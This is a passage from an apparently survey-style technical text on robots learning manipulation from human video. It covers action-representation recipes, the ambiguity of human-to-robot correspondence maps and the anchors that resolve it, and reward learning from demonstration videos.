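Kareer and colleagues describe their recipe as having "no explicit alignment", which is accurate in that no loss term compares human features with robot features and nobody edits robots into the videos. But the recipe provides a good deal of alignment in other ways, and they also write that they aim "to roughly align the action representations".

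The most important part is the definition of an action. Tracking software estimates the 3D positions of 17 points on each hand. From the points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger, the program computes a single position and orientation, as though the hand were the end of a robot arm. It then expresses each movement relative to the current pose, in the same form as the robot's commands. It treats the movement of the person's head camera as the movement of the robot's wheeled base. Kareer and colleagues didn't try to estimate how far the person's hand was open, so the model learned from robot data alone when to open and close the gripper.

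In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's terms, this rule supplies most of Ψ, the pairing of human and robot actions. The model had to learn something closer to Φ, the pairing of states, particularly which human and robot camera images should lead to the same movement.

Language also links the two kinds of data. Annotators described short segments of the human videos in the same way as the robot data, so a phrase that appears in both, such as "pick up the spice bottle", connects a human example to a robot one. The robot task most similar to each human task was also chosen by hand, and that robot data made up half of the mixture.

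The people being filmed also helped, by repeating each task in separate episodes, as operators do when collecting robot data, and by keeping their hands in view. Some also wore wrist cameras like the robot's, which improved the results for the dresser and for clearing the table. According to the conference version, reviewers checked that each demonstrator had followed a prescribed strategy, and about 10% of the episodes failed the review. Kareer and colleagues say they wanted to isolate the visual and physical differences between people and robots. That is a sensible experimental design, but it means we can't tell from their results how well the recipe would work on video of people going about their lives.

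### When people move naturally

Li, Prakash and colleagues studied something closer to that case. They used 532 videos, 28 hours in total, of people cooking without trying to move like a robot. A head camera and four or five cameras around the room filmed the cooking, and the researchers combined the views to get accurate 3D hand positions. They then trained policies for six tasks, including stacking, pouring and handling a book, on a real robot arm.

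They argue that a fully shared representation would be a mistake here. Suppose an encoder maps a human image and a robot image of the same mug to the same features, z. A shared decoder that turns z into an action must then produce the same action for both, even though the person may reach for the handle from the side while the robot has to come down on the rim. Domain confusion would worsen the problem by removing the information about which body is acting.

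Their policy therefore has separate layers for handling human and robot actions. It also keeps the features from every part of the image, whereas many earlier systems compressed them into one summary. With 150 robot demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 41.5% of trials on average, compared with 12.0% for a policy trained on the robot data alone and 17.5% for a version that used the same layers for human and robot actions.

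EgoBridge, which forces human and robot features together, reached only 16.6% with the same data. Most of the shortfall may come from the single-summary design it requires, since a policy with that design and no alignment loss reached 14.7%. The comparison with shared action layers is better evidence that policies need to be able to treat the two bodies differently.

Accurate hand positions mattered too. When Li, Prakash and colleagues replaced them with estimates from a single camera, the only kind possible with most existing video, average success fell to 24.7%. Human data also helped less as the amount of robot data grew. With 500 robot demonstrations per task, the scores were 66.1% with human data and 53.6% without.

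Here the human data seem to have improved fine movements, in contrast to the failures that Kareer and colleagues analysed. On five of the six tasks, every error the robot-only policy made in the runs the researchers examined was a near miss, in which the arm reached the object but failed by a few centimetres. The policy with human data succeeded far more often in the same settings. The researchers had picked settings where human data helped significantly, so the difference is probably exaggerated. For pouring, they couldn't tell whether any knowledge of movement had transferred.

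One study treats people exactly like another robot and the other finds that this hardly helps, but the two do not necessarily contradict each other because they differ in two respects. Kareer and colleagues' demonstrators moved in prescribed ways, and their model was trained on far broader robot data. An experiment that varied both the naturalness of the human movements and the breadth of the robot training could show which difference matters more, but neither study did this.

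### What more human video improves

*EgoScale* (2026) trained a model first on over 20,000 hours of human head-camera video, then on a small amount of matched human and robot data. Each tenfold increase in human video reduced the error in predicting human actions by about the same amount (a log-linear law), and lower error strongly predicted better performance on real robots. According to Yuan and colleagues' summary of *HumanScale* (2026), carefully selected human demonstrations can be better for pre-training than an equal amount of robot data.

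Yuan and colleagues tested which parts of a movement transfer from humans to robots by keeping the robot data fixed and varying the human data from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. They described each human or robot hand by the positions and orientations of its wrist and five fingertips, which takes 108 numbers for two hands. With more human data, both of their models predicted wrist positions more accurately on both robots, but predictions of wrist rotation and fingertips did not consistently improve.

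They suggest that hand trackers are too imprecise to capture small finger movements, and that a robot hand may need different adjustments from a human one to keep hold of an object. Better tracking would help only with the first cause.

The effect on complete tasks was small. After further training on data from a simulated humanoid, the VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% with 1% of the human data to 43.8% with all of it, and the world-action model's rose from 39.6% to 45.4%. With a hundred times as much video, each model succeeded in only 13 or 14 more of 240 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance in either model alone.

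The variety of the video mattered more. When Yuan and colleagues used one large dataset instead of a similar amount of video from many sources, the errors in wrist position were 2.8 to 5.7 times as large. Li, Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern with that dataset, EgoDex, whose 145 hours of laboratory recordings helped their robot less than the 28 hours of cooking video. Cutting video into complete actions and captioning each in detail also reduced error in Yuan and colleagues' tests, so the labels that link human and robot data still matter at this scale.

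If only wrist position transfers well, it may be better to ignore the rest. *Translation as a Bridging Action* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) took only the change in wrist position from human video and discarded the rotation. Its robot data was 72 hours of picking things up and putting them into containers. People demonstrated 15 other tasks, such as opening a microwave and hanging up a mug, for about three hours per task. The robot then attempted these tasks without any robot demonstrations of them.

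The robot succeeded in 12.5% of 120 trials with the full position and rotation of the human wrist, and in 22.5% with position alone. Earlier training on about 600 hours of human movement raised this to 38.3%. The model could use the human data because it also learned to predict wrist position from robot recordings, which included the full robot command. Without that step, success fell to 12.5%.

Most failures occurred where rotation mattered. The robot would approach a drawer handle, then fail to turn its wrist far enough to grip it. In another test, Chen, Jiang and colleagues reduced robot demonstrations of the 15 tasks to wrist positions, as if they had come from people, and success rose to 55.8%. The increase gives some idea of how much performance is lost to differences in appearance and errors in hand tracking, even when human and robot movements are described in the same simple way.

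### Learning without robot data

HumanEgo learned each task from 30 minutes of head-camera video. It needed no robot data because Wang and colleagues built the shared representation by hand. Like the systems that edit a robot into human video, HumanEgo replaces the person's arm with a virtual gripper, and it also marks the tracked objects in the image. It describes every object and hand by its position and orientation, including where each hand is relative to each object. If a hand is 10 cm to the left of the cup in the cup's own frame of reference, moving the camera doesn't change that.

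On the real robot, the arm's joint sensors and a calibrated camera supply the same measurements, so the policy receives nearly the same kind of input as in training. Much of the success seems to come from this representation. Wang and colleagues tested five other methods with the same human recordings, tracking software and controller. Those methods had average success rates between 1.9% and 45.0%, compared with 92.5% for HumanEgo. Even with 15 minutes of video per task, HumanEgo reached 75%.

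The representation also limits what the system can learn. Once the hand closes on an object, the fingers often hide it from the camera, so the software treats the object as fixed relative to the hand. That works for turning a crank or carrying a cup, but not for rolling a pen between the fingers.

In *Tokens of Motion*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present a system that learns a small vocabulary of movements from human hand recordings, with 16 codes for how the wrist travels, 4 for how far the hand is open, and 3 continuous numbers for rotation. For a new robot, they keep this vocabulary fixed and train only a small decoder that turns the codes into that robot's movements. About 100 robot demonstrations were enough to reconstruct a humanoid's movements well, and none of them had to match a particular human recording. But before any of this training, a hand-written rule converts the robot's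 movements into the human format by adjusting for arm length, wrist orientation and hand opening.

### Learning a new task from one video

In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a system that takes one video of a person doing an unfamiliar task and attempts the task on a two-armed robot without further training. On average, the robot took 29 seconds to acquire the new skill and succeeded in 62% of trials. The best ordinary VLA they tested reached 56% after fine-tuning on 50 robot demonstrations per task, which took more than four hours per task, including data collection.

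People and robots work at different speeds. Three seconds in, the person in the video may already be holding the cup while the robot is still reaching for it. HOST therefore places the video and the robot's execution on a common scale of progress through the task. It estimates how far the robot has got, finds the corresponding point in the video, and predicts what the robot's own cameras should see next if the task continues as demonstrated. Then it works out the actions that would produce those images. This last step uses only the robot's own images and actions, so all the translation from human to robot happens when the system predicts the images.

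To teach HOST that translation, Chen, Wang and colleagues first trained it on pairs of robot recordings of the same task, formed from 193,462 robot trajectories covering 229 tasks. They then used 5,847 human videos, each paired with robot trajectories of the same task. Tasks with demonstrations in both the human's and the robot's domain are called alignment tasks. When HOST is given a video of a new task, it has already trained on thousands of examples of how human and robot versions of a task correspond.

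The pairs were not enough by themselves. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave two earlier one-video methods the same underlying model, paired training and test videos, and the better one succeeded in only about 19% of trials. Those methods go directly from the human video to robot actions, without first estimating the robot's progress or predicting what it should see next.

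## When the data determine the correspondence

HOST learned to translate human videos from thousands of examples in which a person and a robot did the same task. It would be easier to record people and robots separately and have a program work out how their bodies correspond. But if two different maps between the bodies fit the recordings equally well, no program can determine from those recordings, however many there are, which map is right.

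### Two doors and a mat

Suppose a room is six metres wide, with identical doors in its left and right walls. A person's position x is measured in metres to the right of the middle, so the doors are at −3 and 3. Each action a is +1 or −1 and moves the person one metre right or left. A robot in the same room has sensors that also report a position from −3 to 3, but the program doesn't know whether the readings increase from left to right or from right to left.

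Some recordings show the person leaving by the nearer door, and others show the robot doing so. The program looks for a function φ that turns the robot's positions into the person's, and a function ψ that does the same for actions. Two solutions fit:

φ(x) = x with ψ(a) = a, or φ(x) = −x with ψ(a) = −a.

With the second solution, the mirror map, a robot step from 1 to 2 corresponds to the person's step from −1 to −2, which is also towards the nearer door. Every other step in the recordings fits just as well, so more recordings of this kind wouldn't help, however many there were.

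Then the person walks to the door at 3 to collect a parcel, and the robot has to copy this. The first map sends the robot to where its sensors read 3, and the mirror map sends it to where they read −3. If the sensor readings increase from left to right, the mirror map sends the robot to the wrong door.

To decide between the two maps, someone lays a mat at the door, at position 3, and records the person and the robot each walking to it. The mirror map turns the robot's walk into one that ends at −3, where there is no mat, so only the first map still fits. The mat is an anchor, meaning a labelled example or shared symbol that ties an item in one domain to an item in the other. An alignment task helps only if it breaks the symmetry, so recordings of the person and the robot standing in the middle of the room would not rule out either map.

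### Maps that preserve good behaviour

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, defined the kind of map that such a program should look for. Their definition uses a function O(s, a), which is 1 if some optimal policy reaches state s and takes action a there, and 0 otherwise. With D for the demonstrator and L for the learner, a reduction from the learner's decision process to the demonstrator's is a pair of functions φ and ψ that meets these conditions:

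- If O_D(φ(s), ψ(a)) = 1, then O_L(s, a) = 1. An action that looks optimal after translation must really be optimal for the learner.
- Every state and action in the demonstrator's optimal behaviour has at least one counterpart in the learner's domain.
- If the pair (φ(s), ψ(a)) is optimal for the demonstrator, then φ(P_L(s, a)) = P_D(φ(s), ψ(a)), where P gives the next state. Acting and then translating leads to the same state as translating and then acting.

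The last condition resembles Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's matching condition, but a reduction also has to preserve optimal behaviour. A reduction doesn't have to be one-to-one. A gripper can hold a cup's rim with either finger on the inside, and both robot states can map to the single human state "cup in hand". Kim and colleagues call two decision processes alignable if a reduction exists in at least one direction.

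Given a reduction, the learner can use the demonstrator's policy π_D. It translates its own state s into φ(s), looks up the action that π_D would take there, and chooses one of its own actions that ψ maps to that action. If g stands for this last choice, the learner's policy is

π_L = g ∘ π_D ∘ φ.

Kim and colleagues proved that π_L is optimal if π_D is. The demonstrator's action is optimal in the translated state, so by the first condition the learner's action is optimal in the original state. A policy that always takes optimal actions is optimal. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, no randomness in the effects of actions, and a technical condition on the transitions between states under a policy.

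The guarantee covers only tasks for which the map is a reduction. In the two-door room, both maps are reductions for leaving by the nearer door, so the robot could use either to leave successfully. However, only one of them is a reduction for collecting the parcel.

The direction of the reduction also matters. Under the theorem, a policy transfers from the simpler process to the richer one, where several states may serve the same purpose. A person usually has more ways to move than a robot, so the natural reduction often runs from the person to the robot. The theorem then transfers the robot's policy to the person, but imitation requires transfer from the person to the robot.

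Sometimes no map from human states to robot states exists. Kim and colleagues note that a person's extra freedom of movement does no harm if the task doesn't require it, because many human states can then map to one robot state. But some tasks do require it, such as holding a small bottle with three fingers while unscrewing its cap with the thumb and index finger of the same hand. A single two-finger gripper has no state in which it does both, so it can't copy this however much data is available.

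### How alignment tasks narrow the choice

For each alignment task i, let Γᵢ be the set of all reductions that work for it. A reduction that works for all N tasks must lie in the intersection Γ₁ ∩ Γ₂ ∩ … ∩ Γ_N. Adding a task can remove reductions from this intersection but never add any. Kim and colleagues compare this to ordinary machine learning, where more training data rules out models that fit the examples by accident and then fail on new ones.

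One example is an arm that turns about a fixed shoulder on a flat table. Until the arm has a goal, rotating it about the shoulder by any angle or reflecting it in any line through the shoulder leaves its dynamics unchanged. There are therefore infinitely many candidate maps from one such arm to another.

Suppose both arms reach for a goal at 30°, and the goal has the same label in both domains. This rules out every rotation, because a rotated arm would reach somewhere else. It doesn't rule out reflection in the line from the shoulder to the goal, which leaves the goal in place and only bends the elbow the other way. If the demonstrator then reaches for a new goal at 80°, a learner using that reflection will reach for −20°.

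A second alignment goal at 100° rules out the reflection, which would move that goal to −40°. A second goal at 210° would not rule it out, and neither would a hundred goals on the same line through the shoulder as the first, because the reflection leaves every point on that line in place.

### GAMA

Kim and colleagues also built an algorithm, Generative Adversarial MDP Alignment (GAMA), that learns the two maps from unpaired demonstrations of shared tasks, meaning that nobody has matched their individual moments. The demonstrations started from different positions, and some were twice as long as others.

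GAMA first fits a policy to the demonstrator's recordings of each task. It then translates a state of the learner, uses the demonstrator's policy to choose an action, and translates that action back. A learned model of the learner's dynamics predicts the next state, which GAMA also translates to complete an imagined step in the demonstrator's domain. GAMA trains a discriminator network for each task to distinguish these steps from real ones, and trains the translation maps to make them hard to distinguish. At the same time, the translated policy has to reproduce the learner's own demonstrations of the task.

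A second theorem makes similar assumptions and also requires that different demonstrator actions always translate to different learner actions. Under these conditions, any maps that perfectly achieve both training aims form a reduction. The theorem doesn't show that there is only one such reduction.

Kim and colleagues knew the correct state map for three pairs of simulated bodies, so they could measure how far each method's map was from it. The table shows the average error.

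| Pair | GAMA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two pendulums | 0.057 | 0.72 |
| Pendulum and pole on a cart | 0.178 | 1.62 |
| Two-link arm and the same arm from another viewpoint | 0.092 | 5.12 |

Several of the other methods first matched moments in the two recordings by stretching or compressing time, which worked badly when the demonstrations started in different places. GAMA also found sensible maps for pairs that aren't strictly alignable. Given a four-link and a three-link snake-like robot, it matched two adjacent joint angles of the longer robot to the two joint angles of the shorter.

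Kim and colleagues then tested whether the maps worked for new tasks. After learning to reach for some goals, the arm had to push a block, trace letters, or reach for 12 new goals placed as far from the first ones as the space allowed. GAMA did these tasks without further practice, and demonstrations translated from the other body were about as useful as demonstrations from the learner's own. Stadie and colleagues' domain-confusion method succeeded when the viewpoint differed by 30° but failed at 180°.

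In the arm experiments, the goal coordinates served much the same purpose as the mat. They were part of the state, and the learned map left them unchanged while translating everything else. Both arms therefore received the same coordinates for the same goal, so a reflected map would send one arm to the wrong place. GAMA was also given the pairing between the learner's tasks and the demonstrator's. It is less clear what ruled out the mirror image for the pendulums, since a pendulum swinging left obeys the same physics as one swinging right. Perhaps the recorded policies tended to favour one side when either would have worked.

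GAMA needs recordings of the demonstrator's actions, which video of a person doesn't provide. Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues (2021) removed this requirement in *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations*.

### The start and the end of a task

Raychaudhuri and colleagues learned a map from states alone, again using unpaired recordings of shared tasks. They point out that a discriminator by itself constrains the map too little, because a map can shuffle states and still produce a realistic-looking collection. The standard remedy in unpaired image translation is cycle consistency, which requires that translating a state to the other domain and back return the original state.

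Cycle consistency prevents a map from merging states, but the map can still match the wrong states. It could send the start of a task to its end, for example, and the return map could undo the swap. Raychaudhuri and colleagues therefore gave each state a score for its position in time, γ^(H−t), where t is the current step, H is the last step and γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.98 and 100 steps, the score rises from 0.13 at the start to 0.36 halfway through and 1 at the end. Training penalised maps that changed a state's score.

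The table gives the learner's scores on new tasks after training on the translated demonstrations. A score of 1 matches expert performance. CycleGAN is the image-translation method that introduced cycle consistency.

| Demonstrator and learner | Full method | Without time scores | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same arm from the opposite viewpoint, reaching | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Same arm from the opposite viewpoint, writing | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
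| Arm with twice the friction, normal arm | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Three-link arm, two-link arm | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Six-legged ant, four-legged ant | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Four-legged ant, cheetah | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Removing the time scores made every result worse. In the last two rows it also made the results erratic, with standard deviations of 0.50 across ten runs. When scores average 0.43 and vary that much, some runs probably found a good map and others a bad one, as one would expect if the data allow both.

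Time scores don't distinguish the two doors, because walking to either takes three steps. In these experiments, the shared tasks provided the remaining information, because each task again had its own discriminator. Performance generally improved with more shared tasks, which Raychaudhuri and colleagues attribute to there being fewer possible maps.

### Comparing distances within each body

Shared tasks require demonstrations from both bodies, so they can't be used with a new robot that can't do anything yet. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that doesn't need shared tasks, Gromov-Wasserstein Imitation Learning (GWIL). GWIL compares the distances between the demonstrator's states with the distances between the learner's states, without comparing a demonstrator state directly with a learner state.

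Each agent needs its own measure of distance, d_D or d_L, between pairs of a state and an action. A coupling u gives the share of each demonstrator pair x that goes with each learner pair y. The squared Gromov-Wasserstein distance is the smallest value, over all couplings, of

Σ |d_D(x, x′) − d_L(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′),

where the sum runs over all x, x′, y and y′. If two of the demonstrator's states are far apart, the matching states of the learner should be far apart too. The dimensions of the two domains don't have to agree.

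For a rough calculation, suppose the person's walk to the parcel consists only of its start at 0 and its end at 3, with equal weight on each. If the robot stops at 2, the best coupling matches start with start and end with end. The distance from start to end is 3 for the person and 2 for the robot, so the sum is 2 × (3 − 2)² × ½ × ½ = 0.5. The sum is 0 if the robot walks to 3, but it is also 0 if the robot walks to −3, because that door is just as far from the middle.

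GWIL turns this measure into a reward, and the learner practises until the distances within its own behaviour match those within the demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues proved a guarantee for cases where some one-to-one map between the two domains preserves distances, rewards, transitions and starting positions. If the demonstrator is optimal, any learner policy that minimises the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is isometric to an optimal one, meaning that a distance-preserving map relates the two. The learner doesn't need to know the map between the domains in advance. But a policy that is isometric to an optimal one can still be very bad. For example, it might walk to the wrong door.

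Other work shows that this ambiguity is a general feature of the measure. *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, every best coupling comes from a distance-preserving map, so a symmetric space has one best coupling for each of its symmetries. *Gromov Wasserstein Optimal Transport for Semantic Correspondences* (2026) matches points between photographs of similar objects. Its program matched points to the wrong side of the object until the researchers added a term that preserved their left-to-right order.

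A large Gromov-Wasserstein distance between two domains can show that no map between them is accurate. *TERRA* (2026) measures how far apart two situations are by the differences in how they develop and in the rewards they bring. With this measure, and under some further conditions, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is at most twice the error of the best possible map, so a distance of 0.4 means that every map has an error of at least 0.2. A distance of 0 is less informative, as the example of the two doors shows.

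### Forwards or backwards

Fickinger and colleagues tested GWIL on three pairs of simulated bodies, using a single demonstration for each. In the first test, a point successfully navigated the mirror image of the demonstrator's maze. The symmetry did no harm in this test because the maze's shape made every policy isometric to an optimal one also optimal.

In the second, a pole on a cart learned to swing upright by imitating a pendulum that did the same. The pendulum's states and actions have three dimensions in total and the cart's have five, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the method still worked. A mirror image is harmless in this task as well, because the pole ends upright whichever side it swings up from.

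In the third test, a two-legged walker learned from a running cheetah, but it moved forwards, the correct direction, only with some random seeds, which set the starting point of training. With others it moved backwards. GWIL's own reward reached about the same level with each of the five seeds, so it could not be used to identify the walkers that moved backwards.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest running the method with several random seeds to find an optimal policy. This works if somebody can recognise the right result, which is easy when a walker is supposed to run forwards. But that person is supplying the information missing from the data, as the mat did. The number of possible results to inspect also doubles with each independent left-or-right ambiguity, so ten ambiguities would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

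A weak reward can also determine the correspondence. In another experiment, the learner received a reward only for reaching the end of the maze, or for keeping the pole up for ten steps in a row. An ordinary reinforcement learning program learned nothing useful from these rare rewards alone. With GWIL's reward added, the learner in the maze did about as well as one with a demonstration from its own body. A policy that went the wrong way would never have collected the reward for reaching the end.

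GWIL also ignores the order of the states in a walk, so a walk from the door to the middle has the same internal distances as a walk from the middle to the door. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, note that any method that compares collections of states in this way has the same limitation, unless its designers build the order into the states, the costs or the permitted matches.

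### What one matched pair can settle

Researchers who translate images from one style to another without paired examples have studied the same ambiguity in more detail. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020) describes the full set of exact solutions. Applying a symmetry of the original domain before any one solution gives another, each symmetry gives a different solution, and every solution can be reached this way. In one experiment, a network trained to translate a domain into itself learned an unwanted symmetry instead of leaving the images unchanged.

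The symmetry doesn't have to be visible. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, give the example of a number x that follows a bell curve with mean μ. Replacing x by 2μ − x leaves the curve unchanged, so a program that compares only the overall distributions can't detect the swap. They report that nearly all continuous distributions allow such rearrangements. In their experiments on rotating handwritten digits by 90°, several standard methods produced well-formed digits that were the wrong number.

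Recordings of movement narrow down the correspondence more than unordered images do, because a map must also preserve the result of each action. Most ways of rearranging a robot's states would violate its dynamics, but the mirror map in the two-door room preserves them exactly, so dynamics can't always determine the correspondence. The same ambiguity can arise when an AI replaces one ontology, the set of states and entities its model uses to describe the world, with another.

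Shrestha and colleagues proved that a single matched pair can be enough to determine the true map if that map is sparse. Roughly, this means that each input feature affects only some output features, in a pattern that distinguishes it from the other input features. Looking for the sparsest map leaves only maps that reorder the features or change each one separately, and matching the distributions reduces these to a finite number. A random matched pair then rules out all but the right one with probability 1.

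The matched pair has to distinguish between the possible maps. In the two-door room, telling the program that the robot's 0 corresponds to the person's 0 doesn't help, because the correct map and the mirror map both send 0 to 0. Any other matched position would distinguish them.

In a test with two-dimensional points, one matched pair reduced the translation error from 0.83 to 0.17. For the rotated digits, the error was 0.20 with one pair, compared with 0.35 for a method that had a label for every image and 0.60 or more for methods with neither pairs nor labels. Turning outlines of shoes into rotated photographs took ten pairs. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to maps that are only approximately sparse and to training that doesn't find the exact optimum.

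Whether this would work for human and robot bodies depends on the variables used to describe them. If each robot joint corresponds to one human joint, the map between joint angles is very sparse. A map from joint angles to hand position isn't sparse, because every joint in the arm moves the hand. The theorem also assumes that the matched pair is exact, but a person and a robot lifting the same cup are seldom in exactly corresponding poses.

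Labeling groups of examples can replace pairing individual ones. According to *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025), as few as two pairs of suitably different groups can be enough to identify the map. Alignment tasks for robots work in much the same way, with the examples from each task forming a group.

### Anchors in recent robot systems

Some recent methods give the learner a small amount of supervision. Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, also criticize methods without paired data because a structure-preserving map between two domains can usually take many forms, perhaps infinitely many. Their method, AdaptDICE, uses a large amount of data from another body, some imperfect recordings from the learner's own body, and as little as one expert demonstration of the new task on the learner's body.

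AdaptDICE uses that demonstration to estimate which of the learner's states and actions are good. It then looks for a map that makes these estimates agree with values already learned for the other body. In the two-door room, one recording of the robot walking to 3 would give that end of the room a high value, and the mirror map would put the high value at the wrong end. Chu and colleagues report consistent gains over other methods in simulation. But someone must get the robot to do the new task once, which third-person imitation was meant to avoid.

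Pairs also seem to help large models trained without an explicit map. In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 on demonstrations from several robots and changed only how they chose the data. Some sets were unpaired, while others contained the same task on two robots, or the same task carried out in nearly the same way. Training was ordinary imitation and never used the pairing directly.

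More varied data steadily improved the results when the camera angle or appearance changed, but when the arm or gripper changed, more variety without pairing raised success in simulation only from 42% to 44%. Pairing improved results by about 23 percentage points on average. This fits the idea that more data of the same kind can't resolve an ambiguity about how two bodies correspond, although a large model may fail to transfer a skill for many other reasons.

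Yang, Finn and Sadigh found the same pattern on real robot arms. Policies trained on a public dataset from one robot never succeeded at two of the dataset's tasks on another robot. After the researchers added paired demonstrations of other tasks, success rose to as much as 75% for putting a strawberry in a pot and 65% for stacking blocks. However, every pair matched one robot with another, and a human hand differs from a gripper more than grippers differ from each other.

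Pairs of robot images are easy to make because a simulator can put two robots in the same pose and draw both. *UniLatent* (2026) uses such pairs to train a network that gives matching poses the same features. Nobody can command a person's hand into a pose this way, so *LACE* (2026) uses body parts that human and robot hands share as anchors. It uses the robot's joint angles to calculate where its parts are, and one robot demonstration provides enough examples. With no robot demonstrations of the task itself, policies using the aligned features outperformed policies using the same vision model without alignment by a reported margin of 65%.

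*BATCH* (2026) matches whole stretches of behaviour, pairing varied human recordings with a limited set of robot ones. The matching allows for differences in speed and skips parts of the human recording that are irrelevant to the task. A video model then learns to turn the human view into the robot's view at the corresponding moment. The tests put the robot in situations that appeared in the human recordings but not in its own training data, so the translation learned from the pairs must also work where there are no pairs.

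## Learning the goal instead of the movement

A robot that only has to reproduce the result of a person's action doesn't need to match its gripper to the person's hand. If the person wanted the cup on the rack, the robot can learn to prefer scenes with the cup there, then find its own way of producing them. This is a form of matching by effect, except that the robot must learn from video which effects matter. The usual method is to learn a reward function from the video, then use it to train the robot by reinforcement learning.

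### Lining up videos by progress

Someone putting five pens in a cup will probably scoop them all up together, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. The two methods share few movements, but both start with no pens in the cup and end with five. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) use this example in *XIRL* to argue that a robot should learn a notion of progress that doesn't depend on the body.

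XIRL trains an encoder φ, a neural network that turns each image into 32 numbers (an embedding), so that images from the same stage of a task get similar embeddings. Suppose frame *t* of one video has embedding *v*, and the frames of a second video have embeddings w₁, w₂ and so on. The program gives each frame *k* of the second video the weight

αₖ = exp(−‖v − wₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖v − wⱼ‖²),

and averages the embeddings wₖ using these weights. It then searches the first video for this average in the same way, which gives an average frame number μ. Training reduces (μ − t)². If the program starts from frame 20 and comes back to frame 23, the loss is 9, and if it comes back to frame 20, the loss is 0. Nobody has to mark matching frames or label the bodies.

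Cycle consistency alone doesn't rule out a backwards match. XIRL probably avoids one because it uses the same encoder for all the videos, and five pens in a cup look much the same whoever put them there.

After training, the program averages the embeddings of the last frames of all the demonstrations to get a goal embedding *g*. The reward for a state *s* is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where κ only sets the scale. The reward rises as the scene comes to look more like a finished task, so the robot gets feedback long before it succeeds.

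Zakka and colleagues tested this in a flat simulated world where an agent pushes three blocks into a marked zone. Three of the agents were sticks of different lengths, and the fourth was a disc with two movable fingers. Their strategies differed a good deal. The longest stick could sweep up all the blocks at once and took 48 steps on average, while the disc took 111. For each agent, the researchers trained the encoder only on videos of the other three, then used the resulting reward to teach the agent they had left out. XIRL's reward worked significantly better than the other learned rewards they tried. Some agents learned faster with it than with the true reward, which they received only at the end of an attempt.

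They also learned a reward from real videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated robot arm. The arm learned faster than with an earlier method that required pairing human frames with robot frames by hand. They did not train a policy on a real robot.

XIRL assumes that every demonstration succeeds, a limitation that *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) tries to address. XIRL also treats whatever the final frames have in common as the goal. If every video ends with the cup upside down on the rack beside a blue towel, the method has no way to distinguish the cup's position, which the person cared about, from the towel, which happened to be there.

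### Reward models trained on many tasks

Like XIRL, which needs a new encoder for each task, *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) learns one task at a time, but it uses a simpler training signal. Its network receives two frames, *u* and *v*, from a video of length *T* and predicts (v − u)/(T − 1), the share of the video that separates them. The prediction is negative when the second frame comes earlier, so the network also learns to recognize when a task is going backwards. During practice, the robot's reward at each step is the predicted distance from the previous frame to the current one, plus a bonus for completing the task.

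With 100 videos per task, a simulated robot arm trained with this reward succeeded almost every time on nine of ten tasks, and the reward worked better than the one the benchmark's designers had written by hand. Most of these videos showed robots. For three tasks, Liu and colleagues used 20 videos of people and only one of the robot, and found that the human videos helped too.

The method predicts poorly when the same image occurs twice in a task. A hand may look the same while reaching for a drawer, four steps from the end, and while withdrawing from it, one step from the end. A network that receives single frames will predict the average, 2.5 steps, for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving it several past frames, which would show the hand's direction of motion.

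Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained *Robometer*, a single reward model for many tasks. They started with a model that already handled images and text, and trained it on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. Robometer takes a written instruction and eight frames of video, and estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it has succeeded. It can also predict which of two videos shows the task done better.

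For successful recordings, the progress label rises with time, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. That rule makes no sense for a failed attempt, so the model learns from failures by comparing them with successes. Training also includes videos with a section played backwards. Other videos are paired with the wrong instruction, and the model should give these a progress of zero. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that robots trained with Robometer in several ways had 2.4 to 4.5 times the success rate of the best alternative.

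Robometer is given an instruction that states the goal, so it doesn't have to infer the goal from a demonstration. Training on human and robot videos teaches it what carrying out an instruction looks like.

### Rewarding the motion of objects

Another approach ignores the hand and tracks what it moves. In *X-Sim* (2025), Dan, Kedia and colleagues start with one video from a camera that also records depth. They scan the objects, track each object's position and rotation through the video, and rebuild the scene in a simulator. A simulated robot then practises with a reward that rises as the objects approach their next recorded pose, roughly

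r = −(distance from the target position) − (difference from the target rotation).

The robot also gets a reward for moving its gripper near the objects, but none for imitating the person's hand. Once it can move the objects as the person did, Dan and colleagues use its simulated attempts to train a second policy that controls a real arm from camera images.

The X-Sim experiments covered five tasks, including putting a shoe on a rack, with ten trials of each. On average, X-Sim's task progress was 30% better than that of methods that tracked the person's hand or other methods that trained in simulation. Copying the hand's path relative to the objects worked well in the kitchen tasks, where the person and the robot could use similar movements, but failed where the arm couldn't reproduce the hand's movements. X-Sim also matched a policy trained on remote-controlled robot demonstrations that had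 taken ten times as long to collect.

Someone still has to choose which objects to scan and track, and that choice partly defines the goal. If a person wipes a counter with a cloth, the important change is that the counter becomes clean, which tracking the cloth would not detect.

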